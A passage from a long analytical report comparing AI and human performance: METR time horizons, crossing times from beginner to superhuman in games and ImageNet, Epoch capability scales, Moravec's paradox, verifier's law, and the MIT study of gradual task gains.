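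Some of the difference comes from the people who set the human times. METR's contractors are new to each task, and METR acknowledges that an experienced employee would probably be faster, so a 27-hour task might take an insider much less time. Scoring also matters. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test, since code can pass its tests and still be unusable.

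The two sources differ less on the speed of progress. If b is again 1 and the mix of tasks stayed the same, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means that OpenAI's internal horizon nearly tripled, doubling about every four and a half months. METR's estimate is somewhat faster, at 3.6 months. At 80% success, Naam finds much slower growth between June and October than the extrapolations predict. So agents may be getting better at tasks they sometimes complete without becoming reliable at the same rate.

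### Tasks that need judgment

In office work, people may still have their widest lead over AI on tasks with no clear test of success. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

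Nobody can yet say how fast, because measuring a time horizon requires many tasks with a clear pass or fail, while a proposed evaluation takes an expert's time to judge and another expert may disagree. METR's researchers also judged whether the proposals suited METR, which the models knew far less about than its staff did, so a person from outside might have done badly too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the employee standard. The same lack of context could help explain that result.

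## How long does AI take to go from beginner to better than the best?

AI took 30 years or more to go from a beginner's level to the level of the best human or beyond at chess, draughts and Go, but about three years at sorting ImageNet photographs. This period is called the crossing time. One forecast implies that language models will go from an average person's level to that of the best people on technical and scientific tests in about five years.

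Most of the estimates below come from AI Impacts. The one for limit hold'em comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. The last two crossings start well above beginner level, so full crossings would have taken longer.

| Skill | First attempt | Start of crossing | End of crossing | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | 1951 | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
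| Go | 1968 | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 | 20 to 21 years |
| ImageNet | 1998 or earlier | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Limit hold'em, from above average | 1983 or earlier | 1997 | 2015 | 18 years |
| Retinal disease, from just below expert | 1996 | 1996 | 2016 | About 10 years, or 20 by these dates |

### How firm are the dates?

The start dates are the weakest part of the table. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The graph shows a program with a beginner's rating of 800 in 1957 but gives no source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950.

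AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that Arthur Samuel's program had reached beginner level by 1956, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose 15 points after shareholders saw it play. A firmer date is 1962, when the program beat Robert Nealey, who won the Connecticut championship four years later. Even counting from 1962, AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to better than the best human players.

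Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found only informed guesses about how well early Go programs played. These guesses suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987, but programs could have passed that level much earlier. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) relied on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

Some of the end dates are also doubtful. The StarCraft crossing ends with AlphaStar's win over a professional who ranked about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AI had reached expert level but not passed the best player. The draughts crossing ends with Chinook's six draws against Tinsley. AI Impacts ends the chess crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest-rated person, Kasparov, was rated 2851. The crossing would be nine years shorter if it ended with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

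The end date for Go is better supported. Five months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played him, which implies a lead of about 360 Elo points. The new version would have been stronger than Ke Jie unless he was more than 360 points stronger than the program that had just beaten him 3–0.

None of these problems could shrink a board-game crossing to a few years. The ImageNet dates depend much more on the choice of human level. AI Impacts treats the trained annotator's error rate of 5.1% as the top of the human range, so its crossing ends in 2015, when a program first beat that rate. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same rate as average. It puts beginners at about twice that rate, which programs reached in 2013, and superhuman performance at half that rate, which they reached in 2017.

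### Width divided by speed

A simple model separates two possible reasons for a long crossing:

crossing time = width of the human range / speed of progress

In chess, AI Impacts measures the human range from 800, a beginner's rating, to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's peak. Programs crossed those 2,082 points in 49 years, an average of about 42 points a year. At that rate, a program needs about 16 years to get from beginner level to the average player's rating of 1500, and another 33 to pass Carlsen.

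This split fits a claim in *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* that in many skills, the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best. If that is true of most work, AI will take longer to go from average to best than from beginner to average.

Chess programs improved at a somewhat uneven pace. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly list starts in 1984 with a program rated 1631. That rating implies gains of about 31 points a year before 1984 and 58 a year from then until 2006. The speed-up is probably exaggerated, because the 1984 program ran on a cheap home processor and programs on larger computers were stronger.

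After 2006 the top rating among chess programs rose by about 47 points a year, to 3558 in July 2020. Programs therefore improved at roughly the same rate before and after they passed the best humans. Some forecasts depend on how far AI surpasses the best humans. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If a chess professional has a rating of 2200, as AI Impacts assumes, the top program in 2020 had only half the lead this definition requires.

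Elo points can't show whether the range of human skill is wider in chess than in, say, radiology. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses standard deviations, which measure how much skill varies within a profession. Its guess, which has "huge error bars", is that AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold. The worst and best of 1,000 people are about six standard deviations apart, so AI would need five tenfold increases to cross that range. That would take five years if effective compute grew tenfold every year, and 50 years if it grew tenfold every decade. AI can therefore take a long time to cross the human range because effective compute is growing slowly, even if the range isn't wide.

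### Is the human range narrow?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that AI should pass through the human range quickly. All human brains have nearly the same design, while a mouse's brain differs enormously from a chimpanzee's, so the gap in ability between an ordinary person and Einstein should be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with a hypothetical AI that reaches a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030. It might then reach an ordinary person's level on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's the next day.

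Some measurements suggest that human ability spans a narrow range, and others suggest a wide one. The writer Gwern cites a 1935 finding by the psychologist David Wechsler that the best and worst of 1,000 people often differ only two- or threefold on abilities such as running. But AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

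These findings are compatible because small advantages can multiply. A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at each of six steps in a project could get about 11 times as much done. So a narrow range of abilities could produce a wide range of results, and AI has to match the results.

The crossing times test more directly whether the human range is narrow. If it is, AI should take far longer to reach beginner level than to get from there to the top. But the first complete chess program already played like a beginner, and programs then took 49 years to pass the best players. Draughts programs took about five years to reach beginner level and 38 more to match the champion. Go and StarCraft programs also spent longer inside the human range than below it. Only ImageNet fits the narrow-range argument. Researchers worked on image recognition for at least 14 years before programs matched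 untrained people, and programs then took three years to reach the top.

Slate Star Codex suggests that the board games took longer because human brains didn't evolve to play chess, so a beginner uses very little of the brain's power and plays almost as badly as possible. Everyone is good at recognizing objects, which would explain why untrained people start near the top on ImageNet. Driving is a counterexample, because it also relies on natural abilities, yet in 2017 Slate Star Codex judged that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. One possible reason is that the cars had better reflexes than any person but coped badly with ice or animals on the road, so their overall performance stayed within the human range.

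The choice of skills also makes crossings look slow. As a commenter on the post points out, people only hold contests against machines where both sides have a chance, so there was no long series of matches in arithmetic. And Yudkowsky's argument is about general intelligence, which a history of single-purpose programs can't test very well. General-purpose language models are a better test.

### Placing people on Epoch's scale

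Language models have taken so many different tests that comparing them requires a common scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. As with Elo ratings, two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

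The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as another model. It then drew a straight line through the scores of the best AI models to find when they reached each group's score.

| Human group | Capability | Date AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (advanced education in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
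| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

AI gained 1.99 points in the 29 months between the first and third dates. Top performers are another 1.99 points above domain experts, so at the same speed, the forecast is another 29 months. AI would take just under five years in total to go from the level of an average person to that of a top performer.

The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the top performers' score, which is probably the largest source of error. That score rests on two results of 90%, one from the best player on the geography test GeoBench and one from a three-time Olympiad gold medalist on a set of competition problems. In its August 2026 update, the lab moved the gold medalist into the domain-expert group.

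The lab warns that most groups have only two to four data points and that the scores come from studies with very different time limits, incentives and tools. It also had to leave out eight benchmarks, most of them easy for people but hard for AI. With those included, the average person appeared more capable than the domain experts, because the experts had mostly taken hard science tests.

### Checking the forecast

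The lab's update, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single scale with separate scales for different abilities. By the end of August 2026, AI had probably passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, more than a year before the forecast date. It had only just matched skilled generalists in agentic work (long tasks with many steps). It was still worse than domain experts at abstract puzzles, and the lab expected it to pass top performers there in mid-2028.

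The puzzle forecast already looks too slow. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where leading models had scored below 1% in March. ARC-AGI-3 measures a similar ability to work out unfamiliar rules, though it isn't one of the tests that define the lab's puzzle scale.

On Epoch AI's overall index, progress is closer to the original forecast. The published index uses different units from the lab's scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and 2.81 on the lab's scale, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 and 2.54. One point on the lab's scale is therefore worth about 20 on the index, which puts top performers at about 184. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would reach 184 around the end of 2027. Two newer models have since overtaken GPT-6 Astra,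 so AI could get there sooner. But the conversion relies on two models with similar scores, and an error of 15 points would move the date by about a year.

An overall score also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress. AI has already settled mathematical problems that the best people could not, so it makes little sense to wait until October 2027 to call it superhuman in mathematics. But on ordinary office work, even the index's two leading models did not meet Hong's employee standard.

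The update also relies on sparse data, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecasts by months and others by years. The two analyses also differ about the past. In science, the update puts every model since 2023 above all the human groups, while the original analysis had domain experts ahead until May 2025. The lab attributes this to the science tests rewarding broad recall, which is a strength of language models but only a small part of doing science.

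### Have crossings sped up?

AI progress on a fixed set of tests has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as among earlier models. On the overall index, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and earlier models by 6. If the range from human beginner to best expert stays the same width, AI would cross it in less than half the time at the faster rate.

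A change of tasks can't easily explain the acceleration, because each measure puts old and new models on the same scale. But the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration. Crossings may therefore have become shorter mainly for skills whose results are easy to check.

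The much larger difference between 49 years for chess and about five for language models is harder to interpret, because much of it probably comes from the change of tasks. The best chess players have practiced for decades, while the annotator who set the top of the ImageNet range had practiced on 500 images. The average people on Epoch's scale were crowdworkers taking academic tests. The human ranges on these tests may therefore be narrower than the one in chess. Chess programs also began on the computers of the 1950s, while language models entered the human range with modern hardware and decades of earlier research.

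AlphaZero went from random play to overtaking Stockfish in four hours of training, passing through the whole range of human chess skill. Those hours aren't a crossing time like the others, because they exclude the years of research that made the method possible. But they suggest that the first crossing of the same range took 49 years mainly because early methods and computers were poor, not because the distance from beginner to champion is inherently so great.

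## Which features of a skill make it fall early?

AI has usually overtaken people early at skills that a program can practice millions of times with easy, reliable scoring, and at skills for which people have left large digital records. A better-known explanation, Moravec's paradox, holds that machines struggle most with the skills evolution has refined longest, such as seeing and walking. It fits housework but not speech recognition or drone racing. For text-based office tasks, researchers at MIT found no sharp order in which skills fall. AI improved gradually at both short and long tasks between 2024 and 2025.

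### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both extremely well without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In Moravec's view, it seems difficult only because people are not yet good at it, so a machine doesn't need much skill to compete.

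*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) argues that the human genome is too small to specify each connection in the brain. The genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while a record of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's general layout and the rules by which it learns. Leading AI models already use more computation than a brain does in 30 years, and far more data, so if people are still better at something, their brains must have a better way of learning it. Evolution had the most time and reason to improve learning for skills that were both ancient and vital to survival.

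Erdil's version of the paradox also gives a test that doesn't depend on knowing when a skill evolved. If evolution has strongly optimized a skill, nearly everyone inherits a good design, so people differ little in how well they perform it. A skill is therefore likely to be automated early if the best people far exceed the median person after the same amount of training. On this basis, Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management before car repair, plumbing or surgery.

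The few measurements of human differences fit this idea, since people vary much less in running speed than in research output. Some evidence from within single skills also supports it. On ImageNet, programs gained on people mainly by telling animals apart, while people kept their lead longest on everyday objects. In speech, people still seem to be better at following one voice among several.

But speech recognition as a whole fits Erdil's test poorly. Nearly everyone understands speech well, so the test would predict that AI succeeds at it late. Programs instead matched professional transcribers on telephone calls about eight years before they reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Drone racing needs fast vision and precise control, yet a program beat human champions in 2022.

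Erdil discusses another exception, basic communication, an old skill at which computers far outdo people. The proposed reason is that evolution put little pressure on communicating well, because it brings little advantage when others do it badly. That may be right, but nobody can measure past evolutionary pressure directly, and a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can appeal to that pressure afterwards. The gap between the best and the median person is easier to measure, but only if both have trained equally, which isn't the case in chess, where the best players have practiced for decades.

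### Does the pattern come from what researchers study?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it mainly reflects which problems interest AI researchers. Discussion concentrates on tasks where people and computers differ, because tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, are too dull to discuss, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts, offer little progress to report.

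A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is then zero. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 20 of the rest, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.82. The paradox would seem to hold strongly, even though it does not hold across all 400 tasks.

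A fair test of the paradox needs tasks that nobody chose for being surprising. Some recent benchmarks come close, and they mostly contradict its literal version. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how hard people and three AI models found the same puzzles, including mazes, Minesweeper and Sudoku. Puzzle difficulty correlated about as closely between people and a model (0.59 to 0.72) as between two models (0.60 to 0.72).

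*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks that people do on a computer. The agents did badly on 76% of the tasks rated hard for people, 57% of the medium ones and 44% of the easy ones. If the paradox were literally true, the agents would have done worst on the easy tasks.

The exceptions still look much as Moravec would expect. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents often fail at tasks that people find easy, because those tasks require perception and interaction with the screen. On most tasks in *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, the models were right about as often as two human experts agreed with each other. On its perception tasks, the experts always agreed, but the models' average accuracy was below 30%.

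The two findings are compatible. Within one kind of task, extra steps make an item harder for both people and AI, but AI can still be much weaker at perception than at text. Narayanan's objection explains why people notice the mismatches and overlook everything else, but not why so many of the mismatches involve seeing and moving. It also does little to weaken Erdil's version, which depends on how much people differ at a task rather than how hard they find it.

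Narayanan was right that relying on Moravec's paradox is dangerous. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks suddenly improved around 2012. The main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec wrote, but researchers had not yet run them on fast graphics processors. In January 2026, Narayanan warned that assuming robotics would stay hard was "false comfort", and by September general-purpose language models had become serious competitors in robot control.

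### Closed and open domains

Narayanan distinguishes closed domains such as chess, which fixed rules define completely, from open ones such as law and scientific research. For decades, reasoning programs did well in closed domains but failed in open ones, where they needed common sense. Narayanan therefore doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that AI can master, and describes superhuman AI reasoning as a myth.

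The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against that last claim. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics and has large consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the next day. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the AI's explanation of the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

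This proof also partly answers the worry about selection. OpenAI's models had solved under 10% of the open problems they were given for the October release, so a skeptic could suspect that those problems happened to suit AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nobody chose it after seeing what AI could do, though it is only one problem.

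Mathematics is also about as closed as a domain can be, because Lean's rules determine whether a proof is valid. So the proofs refute Narayanan's doubts about reasoning but fit the distinction between closed and open domains. That distinction fails for translation and medical scans. AI has matched professionals at translating some languages and at reading scans for some diseases, though no fixed rules define a good translation or a correct reading.

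In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan argued that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be verified, and gave creativity as the clearest example of a task whose results can't be. The proofs of the following autumn show that this distinction is too simple. A checker can't score an idea, but it can score the proof that the idea leads to, so a program can still use the checker to test its ideas.

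Other kinds of creativity have no such check. A conceptual breakthrough can take a century to verify, a point raised in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it. That argument is about who should choose the questions, so it isn't evidence that AI would choose them badly.

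### Cheap scoring

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can verify the results. Such a task has five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A system can check many solutions at once.
- The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
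- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Skills fall earlier when attempts can be checked quickly, because a program trained by reinforcement learning learns from scored attempts. If a check takes one second, 1,000 computers can score about 86 million attempts a day, but if it takes an hour of an expert's time, 1,000 experts working eight-hour days can score 8,000.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google program that proposes solutions, checks them automatically and builds on the best ones. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 identical smaller ones. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, but finding out whether it improves health takes years.

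The results of a skill can become easier to check over time. Answer keys do this for mathematics problems, good sets of tests do it for software, and the proof assistant Lean has done it for proofs.

A simulator can also score attempts quickly and with little effort. The racing drone Swift practiced in a simulator, where it could attempt a course repeatedly without breaking anything. A robot that practices on real dishes can handle only a few at a time. Simulated kitchens exist, but they match real kitchens much less exactly than a simulated chessboard matches a real one. This explains why machines surpassed people at drone racing before laundry, although both require perception and movement.

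*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) lists eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning, including clear feedback and large sets of digital examples. It describes tasks that require long chains of reasoning as generally unsuitable. Chess and Go are exceptions because a computer can simulate the games quickly and perfectly, and so generate millions of examples.

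Mathematical research is now one of AI's strongest fields, which goes against two of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's other criteria. They expected machine learning to work best where no long reasoning was necessary and where users could tolerate errors, but mathematical research requires long reasoning and a finished proof can't contain errors. AI does well there because a reliable checker can discard wrong attempts, so even a program that fails 999 times in 1,000 can deliver a proof that is certain to be correct.

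A skill that is easy to score can still take AI a long time to master. Computers could check formal proofs decades before AI could find difficult ones. Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success, because if a program always fails, every attempt gets the same score and the scores don't show which attempts were better. Language models first learned enough mathematics from human writing to solve some problems, then improved by practicing on more.

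Wei's argument has two weaknesses. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify", so anyone can explain away a failure by saying the task may be impossible. He also supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most benchmarks but, as he acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to score rarely becomes popular. This evidence therefore has the same selection problem as Moravec's paradox.

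METR's recent tests are better evidence because they cover both kinds of task. Models did well on coding and optimization, which a computer can score, but poorly on designing new evaluations of AI, which experts have to judge.

### Records of expert work

AI has also mastered skills that are hard to score by learning from existing examples. No program can reliably judge a translation, as the misleading automatic rankings of 2025 showed, but translation programs could learn from the enormous amounts of translated text that people had published. Similarly, speech programs learned from recordings with transcripts, and the scan-reading program RADAR learned from reports that hospitals already had. AlphaFold's predictions about new proteins were hard to test, so it learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out.

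The supply of data also helps explain why AI can be better at some parts of a skill than others. In 2020, speech recognition programs made more errors transcribing Black Americans than white Americans, probably because of a shortage of recordings of Black speakers. In an Epoch AI interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, the interviewer attributes some of AI's uneven performance within mathematics to its training data.

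Brynjolfsson and Mitchell point out that a program trained to copy people's decisions may be no better than those people, unless it can also learn from independent evidence. For skin cancer, that evidence can be a biopsy, which shows whether a doctor judged a photograph correctly. The results so far broadly fit this idea. AI beat the experts at predicting protein structures and hurricane tracks, where the correct answers came from measurements. In diagnosing eye disease, where the answers were mostly the pooled opinions of doctors, AI has only been shown to match them.

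A program that learns from human examples can sometimes surpass an individual expert, because it can combine what it learns from many people. That may be why some programs now beat an individual professional translator. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, without human examples, so large records of expert work can't be a requirement.

### How the explanations compare

The table compares the four explanations on ten skills. The last four columns show whether a skill has each feature that should make AI succeed early: little refinement by evolution, fixed rules, easy scoring, and large records to learn from. The entries are rough judgments, not measurements.

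| Skill | AI matched experts | Little refined by evolution | Fixed rules | Cheap scoring | Large records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-player poker | 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Transcribing clear English | 2017 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Translation | 2023, for some languages | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reading medical images | 2016, for some diseases | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
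| Predicting protein structure | 2020 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Proving theorems | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Drone racing | 2022 | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Housework | Not yet | No | No | No | No |
| Designing tests of AI | Not yet | Yes | No | No | No |

If "partly" counts as half, large records correctly predict the outcome for 8 of the 10 skills, easy scoring for 7.5, evolution for 6.5 and fixed rules for 6. Changing two or three entries could reverse these differences, so they are too small to show which feature predicts best, and the clear failures are more useful.

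Transcription and drone racing count against the evolutionary explanation. So does designing AI tests, a very new skill at which people are still better. Transcription, translation and reading medical images count against the idea that AI needs fixed rules. Translation is the main counterexample to the idea that skills fall early when results are easy to score. The idea that skills fall early when AI has large records to learn from has most trouble explaining drone racing.

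Physical skills that are easy to score or have plenty of data are a better test of the four explanations than housework, the standard example of Moravec's paradox, because all four predict that AI will master housework late. Drone racing and driving are two such skills. Driving relies on abilities that evolved long ago, but it produces a lot of recorded data, and Waymo's cars already have fewer serious crashes than the average driver.

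Of the ten skills in the table, the eight that AI has mastered are either easy to score or have large records, and the two where people are still ahead are neither easy to score nor well recorded. This pattern is limited evidence, because two features can explain more cases than one, the outcomes were known before the table was filled in, and there are only two skills where people still lead. But the explanation makes sense, because both features give a program many examples of what counts as success.

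Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that AI will first match people at tasks where it has the largest advantage in data and where evolution has given the brain's learning methods the smallest advantage over AI's. This would explain why a robot may need more practice than a person to learn the same movement, which easy scoring alone does not explain.

Erdil also gives a good reason to distrust any simple rule, because earlier rules described the AI methods of their day. An influential 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to tasks that programmers could specify in advance, just before neural networks made that unnecessary. Economists then described AI as a technology for making predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. The emphasis on easy scoring may likewise reflect the reinforcement learning of the mid-2020s, and it would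 become obsolete if a new method learned well from sparse or vague feedback.

### Is there a sharp order?

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that AI improves gradually at most tasks at once, a pattern they call a rising tide. If AI mastered tasks in a sharp order, workers would instead see it go from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding within a short time, which they call a crashing wave.

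The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks from a US Department of Labor database of job tasks, choosing those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. Language models then completed realistic examples of each task. People experienced in the work rated every answer from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

The first results, from March 2026, covered more than 17,000 ratings on over 3,000 tasks. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the success rate of leading models rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. By July 2026, Mertens and colleagues had more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models on 6,648 tasks. In this larger data set, the success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70% over the same period.

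Success depended surprisingly little on length. If p is the probability of success and T is the time in minutes that a person needs, the fitted curve for all models is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

Mertens and colleagues' curve gives a success rate of 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours). Newer models raised success rates by a similar amount at every task length. When the researchers analyzed METR's data in the same way, the curve was steeper, with a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27. Making a task ten times longer would cut a 60% success rate to 34% with the METR slope, but only to 53% with the shallower one.

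The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the kind of task. METR's tasks often have a single correct result, so one mistake can spoil hours of good work, whereas a manager may accept a report with a minor flaw. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

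Success also varied between job groups, but no group differed greatly from the rest. The table shows results for 7 of the 22.

| Type of job | Success rate | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
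| Science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The low score for legal work fits Narayanan's view that the lack of a quick way to check legal arguments holds AI back. It counts against the data explanation, because lawyers have left centuries of written judgments. But the score rests on only 600 ratings, and the gap between legal and business tasks is about six points.

The result for computing and mathematics fits less well with the idea that skills fall early when they are easy to score. Software is among the easiest work to check automatically, yet models did no better at it than at business tasks. Longer tasks explain only about half of the gap between computing and healthcare. The test itself may explain much of the rest, because the models had to answer in no more than 700 words and couldn't open files or use software, so they couldn't run code and correct it. Programmers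 may also be stricter judges.

A flat curve shows that tasks don't fall in a sharp order by length, but they could still fall in a sharp order by some other feature. In the July keynote, Narayanan notes that a 70% success rate can mean that an agent always succeeds at 70% of tasks, or that it fails unpredictably at any of them. The first would sharply divide the tasks AI has mastered from those it hasn't. The published averages are consistent with either case. The study also excludes purely physical work, and it doesn't cover models released after the third quarter of 2025, so it can't show whether progress has stayed as gradual since then.

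Mertens and colleagues project that if the trend continues, AI will produce acceptable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

Attempts to rank whole occupations have also failed to find a clear order. For *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) had online workers score job activities on an extended version of the 2017 criteria. On a five-point scale, the middle half of all occupations fell between 3.40 and 3.50. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored as the most suitable for machine learning and massage therapists as the least. Most occupations have similar averages because they mix suitable and unsuitable tasks.

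Schaal (2025) had three AI models rate about 19,000 job tasks on features based on Erdil's argument, such as how much human performance varies and how much data exists (*A theory-based AI automation exposure index*). Management, science and engineering were rated the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. These ratings correlated negatively with the 2018 scores. Neither ranking measured how well AI does the work, so the disagreement mainly shows how much a ranking depends on the theory behind it.

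Maintenance is near the bottom of Schaal's ranking but had the highest success rate in the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues. The results are compatible because Schaal rated all the tasks in a job, while the MIT study covered only those that involve text. A language model may be able to write up a repair long before a robot can carry it out.

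## Did researchers foresee the order?

In 2016, machine-learning researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. They were about right on poker, transcription and translation. But they expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI matched the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. AI reached the Putnam milestone first. Respondents to later surveys made similar mistakes about mathematics.

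### How the 2016 survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each respondent received only a few randomly chosen milestones, so some milestones had as few as 24 answers.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. AI could therefore reach a milestone before anyone demonstrated it, which makes some outcomes hard to judge. The forecasts for truck driving and surgery came from separate questions about when machines could do a whole occupation better and more cheaply than people.

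Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a rising probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and published the date when the average reached 50% as the "median". This is not the middle respondent's date. If three people gave chances of 90%, 60% and 0% by 2030, the average would be 50% and the published date would be 2030, even though two of the three thought success by then was more likely than not.

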